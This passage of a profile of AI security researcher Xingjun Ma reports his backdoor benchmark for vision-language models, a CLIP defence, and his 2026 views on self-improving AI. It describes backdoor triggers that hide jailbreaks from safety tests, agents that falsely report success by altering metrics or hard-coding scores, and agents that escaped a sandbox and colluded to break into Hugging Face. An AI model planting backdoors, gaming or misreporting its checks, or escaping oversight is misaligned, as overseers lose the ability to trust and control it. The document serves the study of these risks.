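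Such a model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projection layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the answer. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the other two parts on about 20,000 examples, of which about 1% contained a trigger. The trigger could be in the text, the picture or both.

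A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a model that writes freely can go wrong in more ways. The benchmark covers five:

- targeted refusal, in which the model declines to answer;
- malicious injection, in which it answers correctly but adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement;
- jailbreak, in which it complies with harmful requests;
- concept substitution, in which it mistakes one thing for another in an otherwise fluent answer;
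- perceptual hijack, in which it describes a picture of the attacker's choosing whatever the real picture shows.

The table shows how often four of the simpler attacks succeeded when the trigger was present. The first figure in each cell is for LLaVA-1.5 and the second for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Aim | Trigger in text | Small patch in picture | Image blended into picture | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
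| Targeted refusal | 100% / 100% | 0% / 5% | 97% / 64% | 100% / 100% |
| Malicious injection | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 94% / 30% | 99% / 100% |
| Jailbreak | 100% / 100% | 32% / 37% | 95% / 69% | 100% / 100% |
| Concept substitution | 73% / 78% | 17% / 20% | 70% / 36% | 78% / 39% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98% / 99% | 1% / 3% | 94% / 72% | 99% / 99% |

Text triggers are the greater danger at this level of poisoning. Even when the attacker trains a model on a trigger that combines text and a picture, the model mostly learns the text. For targeted refusal on Qwen2.5-VL, the text half alone worked 99.8% of the time and the picture half alone never did. The small patch had low success rates at this level, but when the researchers raised the share of poisoned examples to 5%, it caused refusals in LLaVA-1.5 99% of the time.

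Ordinary tests would not reveal most of these backdoors. Scores on a standard set of questions about pictures fell by only about a point and a half, from 76.7 to 75.2 for LLaVA-1.5 with a text trigger. The original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 36% of harmful requests. After the researchers planted a jailbreak with a text trigger, it complied with nearly all of them when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. The compromised model would therefore have looked safer than the original in a safety test without the trigger.

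The 2025 version did not test ways of detecting poisoned data or removing the backdoors, so it does not show whether a method like ABL would help here. Defences seem to have been added later, as the University of Melbourne lists a 2026 conference version whose title refers to a benchmark for "Backdoor Attacks and Defenses".

### Protecting CLIP without retraining it

Ma also returned to adversarial examples in work on CLIP. This model has one encoder for pictures and another for text, which are trained to give a picture and its description similar encodings. To classify a photograph, a program compares its encoding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. An attack on the photograph can therefore disrupt every task that relies on matching pictures with text.

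Adversarial training of the whole model takes a lot of computation and can damage what the model has already learned. Jiaming Zhang, Ma and others had earlier tried a method that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces the words around the class name with numbers that training can adjust. Their follow-up, *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds such adjustable numbers, called prompts, to both encoders and at all 12 layers. It also inserts small two-layer networks meant to repair the damage an attack does inside the model. If an attack shifts one of the model's internal values from 0.2 to 0.5, the repair network should learn to add −0.3, and it should add roughly nothing when the picture is untouched.

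Training minimises the loss on clean pictures plus α times the loss on attacked ones. The weight α starts near 0, reaches 2.5 halfway through and ends near 5, so the system learns the task before the defence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 11 sets of pictures, including flowers, aircraft, food and textures. The table gives the average accuracy for one version of CLIP. The repeated-gradient attack takes 100 small steps. AutoAttack is a demanding combination of several attacks, including one that uses no gradients. In the last column, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may make larger changes.

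| Method | No attack | Repeated gradient | AutoAttack | No access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected CLIP | 65.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 25.4% |
| The team's earlier text-only method | 73.9% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 31.1% |
| FAP, a rival | 68.5% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 41.0% |
| APD, a rival | 67.5% | 40.7% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 49.9% | 48.9% | 58.8% |

The results under AutoAttack are the most impressive. NAP-Tuning loses one point of robustness when the attack gets stronger, while the two competing methods lose more than half of theirs. This makes it less likely that NAP-Tuning only hides useful gradients from the attacker, the fault that Athalye and colleagues found in many defences in 2018. The same column shows that the team's earlier method gave almost no protection once the attacker could also see the text side of the model.

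The figures are weaker than they look for two reasons. In the first two attack columns, the attacker could change each colour value by only 1 level out of 255, an eighth of the limit in Ma's earlier work on adversarial training. The average accuracy without an attack also hides large differences between datasets. Training on 16 pictures per class raised accuracy from 25% to 56% on aircraft and from 71% to 96% on flowers, but lowered it from 67% to 58% on ImageNet and from 86% to 61% on food.

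NAP-Tuning still offers a better trade-off than retraining the picture encoder, though. On a smaller version of CLIP, a method that retrains the encoder kept only 37% accuracy on clean pictures and took 123 minutes to train on one dataset, while NAP-Tuning kept 69% and took 99 minutes. A leading computer vision journal, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, published the work in 2026.

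### Testing commercial models

In January 2026 Ma and 20 co-authors published a 41-page safety evaluation of AI companies' products. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, 2026) also covers three other models, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL and Grok 4.1 Fast, and two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. The project's web page, *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues), adds ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. The evaluation includes both American and Chinese systems and covers text, images and combinations of the two.

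His other 2026 publications listed by the University of Melbourne include papers on the political bias of language models, on how reliably they search for and read scientific papers, and on how weak defences can help an attacker build stronger jailbreaks. The university credits him with 140 works in all.

### Teaching, co-authors and reviewing

At Fudan, Ma has taught a graduate course called Trustworthy Machine Learning and an introductory AI course for high-school students. He has also worked with colleagues on a Chinese textbook about the security of AI data and models. In 2026 he published a chapter in English, "Model safety: adversarial attacks", which may be part of an English counterpart of that book.

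He has advertised for students, postdocs and interns in trustworthy AI, multimodal learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI. It is less clear which of his co-authors are his own students. Nine Fudan researchers come directly after Ma in the author list of the 2025 survey. Seven of them also worked on the 2026 safety report: Yifeng Gao, Yixu Wang, Xin Wang, Yifan Ding, Hengyuan Xu, Yunhao Chen and Yunhan Zhao. These seven are probably the core of his group.

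Two younger collaborators from before the move have continued to work with him. Yige Li, who led the ABL paper, also led a 2024 benchmark of backdoors in language models with Ma, and had moved from Xidian to Singapore Management University by 2025. Hanxun Huang, who led the work on unlearnable examples, was still at Melbourne in 2025. That year he published two papers with Li, Ma and Bailey, one on attacks against CLIP and one on finding poisoned examples in its training data.

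Ma also reviews submissions as a programme committee member for machine learning conferences, which publish much of the field's important work. He served on the committees of ICLR every year from 2019 to 2025, and of ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2024. He has also served on those of the main computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, and of general AI conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI. He has reviewed for 11 journals, including *Nature Communications*, *Pattern Recognition* and the *International Journal of Computer Vision*.

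## His views on self-improving AI, alignment and regulation in 2026

In September 2026, Zhang Jing wrote an article about self-improving AI for The Paper, a Shanghai news site, based partly on an interview with Ma. ScienceNet reprinted the article, which also gives Ma's titles at Fudan, on 23 September. It includes a good deal of background on OpenAI, Anthropic and American politics, so some of its opinions may not be Ma's.

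In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems, generation after generation. Some teams try to improve the model itself, while others work on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs it on tasks and records the results. Zhang quotes an OpenAI statement of 22 September that fully autonomous RSI had not yet happened.

### Changing the measure of success

Ma expects AI with more autonomy to pursue quick results, and thinks it may drift away from what people want as it improves itself. In his own research on recursive self-improvement, models sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had instead changed the metric for completion. The researchers discovered this only when they checked afterward. Checking also gets harder as the code grows more complex and the reports get longer, so people have to ask the AI what it did without knowing how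 far to trust the answer.

Ma gives no figures, but Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) measured the problem in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, using public records from five systems that rewrite their own harnesses. They looked for edits that raised a score without improving the system, or that broke rules such as those on data access. In their opening example, two lines among many harmless changes replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. The share of rounds with at least one such edit ranged from 18% to 85% across the five systems. These rates are approximate because the language model that checked the edits makes some mistakes.

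Similar things happen when agents write programs or train models. In an early version of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI asked agents to speed up programs for graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the score improved but performance on the real task did not. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes agents that had ten hours to train a small model for a particular test. Some trained it on the test questions, and others downloaded a model someone else had trained.

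Self-improvement does not always make this worse, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents in which each new version was made by rewriting an earlier one's harness. On programming tasks that were not used to select later versions, the first agent gamed the scoring at a rate of 55%. The rate fell to 39% and then 32% in later versions, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The behaviour Ma describes is therefore common, but its frequency seems to depend heavily on how the self-improvement process is designed.

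### The Hugging Face break-in

Zhang illustrates Ma's point about quick results with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Zhang, the agents worked out that downloading the answers was the faster way to solve their problem, and several conspired to steal the answers. Zhang does not make clear whether this explanation comes from Ma.

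METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reached a different conclusion in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys. The attack also involved far more than "several" agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *AI入侵危机的安全深思* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site TMTPost.

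METR's version fits Ma's research better than Zhang's does, because an agent that studies how its work is scored is more like one that rewrites the metric than like a student who copies the answers.

### Is talk of doom exaggerated?

Zhang also asked about the argument in Silicon Valley that month between those who wanted to slow AI down because it might destroy humanity and those who thought the danger was a hoax. Ma saw two technical reasons for slowing down. Developers may spend enormous resources without getting the results they expect, and a powerful agent that escapes control could do real harm, for example through cyberattacks. But he said AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of doom is exaggerated.

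He added the condition that safety must advance along with capability. Without clear boundaries, he said, AI could develop into powerful agents with no effective restraints. The main question would then be whether people could still understand and control them.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. According to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that month that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

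Ma and Christiano are worried about the same behaviour. Ma treats it mainly as a fault in training that better goals and rewards can correct, while Christiano thinks it may lead to disaster within a few years. Calling AI a tool does not resolve this disagreement, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also built as tools. Ma gives no probability or date, which makes his view harder to test than Christiano's.

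In their review *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Pu, Gao and colleagues at Renmin University found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene. At least in published research, then, Ma's condition that safety keep up does not yet seem to be met.

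### Putting safety into training

Ma sees the ultimate aim of alignment as connecting AI with human values, social norms and the law, so that people can eventually manage agents much as they manage other people. This is difficult because agents have no built-in values and depend on rewards to shape their behaviour.

Developers have often aligned chatbots with data, for example by training them on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Zhang writes, without attributing the judgement to Ma, that this approach struggles with agents. This fits Ma's next point. He says that as agents evolve, their possible goals multiply almost endlessly and in many directions, so nobody can prepare examples for all of them. He points to early research that instead puts "guideposts" into the goals or rewards, to set boundaries before the agent starts to change.

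Ma also gives an economic reason for making safety part of training the base model, the general model from which developers build their products. Developers have usually trained a model first, then tested it for safety and added more data to fix any problems they found. If the model also improves itself during training, a badly designed boundary could lead a week of expensive computing to produce a model that has learned to slack off. He thinks China has plenty of AI safety researchers but could do better at getting their work into base model training.

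An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, which Pu and colleagues describe, shows why fixing problems afterwards may not be enough. One agent did programming tasks and another improved it. The researchers planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a secure program would normally reject. The improving agent then added a permanent instruction to skip checking that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even on harmless tasks. Further improvement on clean tasks did not remove it.

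In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy close to Ma's guideposts, using security checks to help decide which updates a system keeps. Suppose one update scores 90 by getting around a permission check, while another scores 85 and respects it. A system that selects by score alone keeps the first, but one that requires every update to pass the security check keeps the second.

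The main weakness of this approach is that an agent may also game the new check. Ma's own finding about altered metrics supports this worry and is a reason to keep some controls out of the agent's reach.

Chinese researchers debated the same choice at two meetings in 2026. At a Shanghai forum in July, Ma's collaborator Yu-Gang Jiang said that people need both moral education and police, as Long and Wang (2026) report in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, told the same forum that external patches and guardrails had stopped working because models that can reason and plan find the gaps in them.

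A forum in September discussed how the focus of AI safety is shifting from what chatbots say to what agents do. *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* (Lü, 2026) does not name Ma among the speakers, but several of them raised problems he discusses. Shao Jing of the Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that a model may forget its original alignment after a few rounds of self-improvement. An agent that once could save files only to a private drive might start saving them to a public one. Her colleague Zhang Jie preferred to treat AI as a black box and control its behaviour from outside. He compared this to aviation, which became very safe without anyone needing to fully understand why planes fly.

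### The Safe RSI project

Ma's team is working on what he calls "Safe RSI". The team has found that occasional cases of agents escaping their limits help it understand safety problems and design better methods of self-improvement. Ma said researchers mostly deal with 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and that the remaining one appears only in special circumstances but may have serious consequences.

Such a failure takes many test runs to find. If it occurs at random in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day. Random testing may also never produce the circumstances that trigger the failure, just as the models in Ma's backdoor benchmark looked safe until the trigger appeared. Ma admits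 that the search may not be profitable but considers it worthwhile as science. He also hopes to turn the results into methods that companies can use in training.

The team does not seem to have published a paper under the name Safe RSI, so readers cannot yet judge its methods or check how often its models changed their metrics. Two related surveys have come out. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites one of them, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and lists Ma and Jiang among its roughly 30 authors. The online index *Xingjun Ma* includes the other, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), among Ma's papers.

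The second survey discusses two ways that agents that change themselves can lose their alignment. Training on their own output can make them refuse fewer harmful requests, and the experience they store can contain unsafe habits that override their original rules. Shao et al. (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed the second problem even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This finding supports Ma's concern about drift but does not show whether his project can prevent it.

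### Rules in China, Europe and the United States

Ma thinks well of China's approach to regulation, which he called balanced. He said the country had moved from rules on content to rules on agents, then robots and other embodied AI, with detailed standards, broad coverage and a quick response to new problems. He considered the rules representative because the authorities consult many companies before publishing them. This consultation is evidence that industry has a say, but it does not show how well the rules work or how much influence anyone outside industry has. Zhang mentions a recent example, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published that September.

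Zhang reports Ma as saying that the EU grades AI strictly by risk and bans high-risk uses, which makes some people inside the EU worry that the law will stifle innovation. The claim about the ban is wrong. The EU's AI Act prohibits a narrower group of practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in most workplaces. High-risk systems, including those used to choose job applicants or assess people's credit, are legal if they meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

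The EU had just postponed those requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay suggests that lawmakers took complaints about the burden seriously, so Ma's point about innovation has some basis, even though his description of the law does not.

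The article describes the United States as putting development first, with fairly loose rules but some disclosure requirements for companies that build the most advanced models. Zhang does not attribute this passage to Ma.

Ma expects regulation everywhere to become stricter and more complete. It first addressed the output of large models and is now turning to the actions of agents, and he expects it to deal increasingly with agents whose values drift as they evolve. He wants these rules to set a minimum level of safety without holding back technical progress.

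Ma recommends continuous, independent third-party monitoring for organisations that use agents in office work, finance or government. It should cover both the agents an organisation installs and those its employees use on their own, help prevent leaks of sensitive data, and make agents' actions traceable. He compared companies that ignore the risks to ostriches with their heads in the sand.

Shao Jing presented figures at the September forum that support the case for such monitoring. In them, agents that operate a computer fell for risky links 50% to 80% of the time, and 20% to 50% of the time even with guardrails. The monitoring also needs to be technically independent, because an agent that can change the metric for its own work may be able to change a monitor that runs inside the same system.
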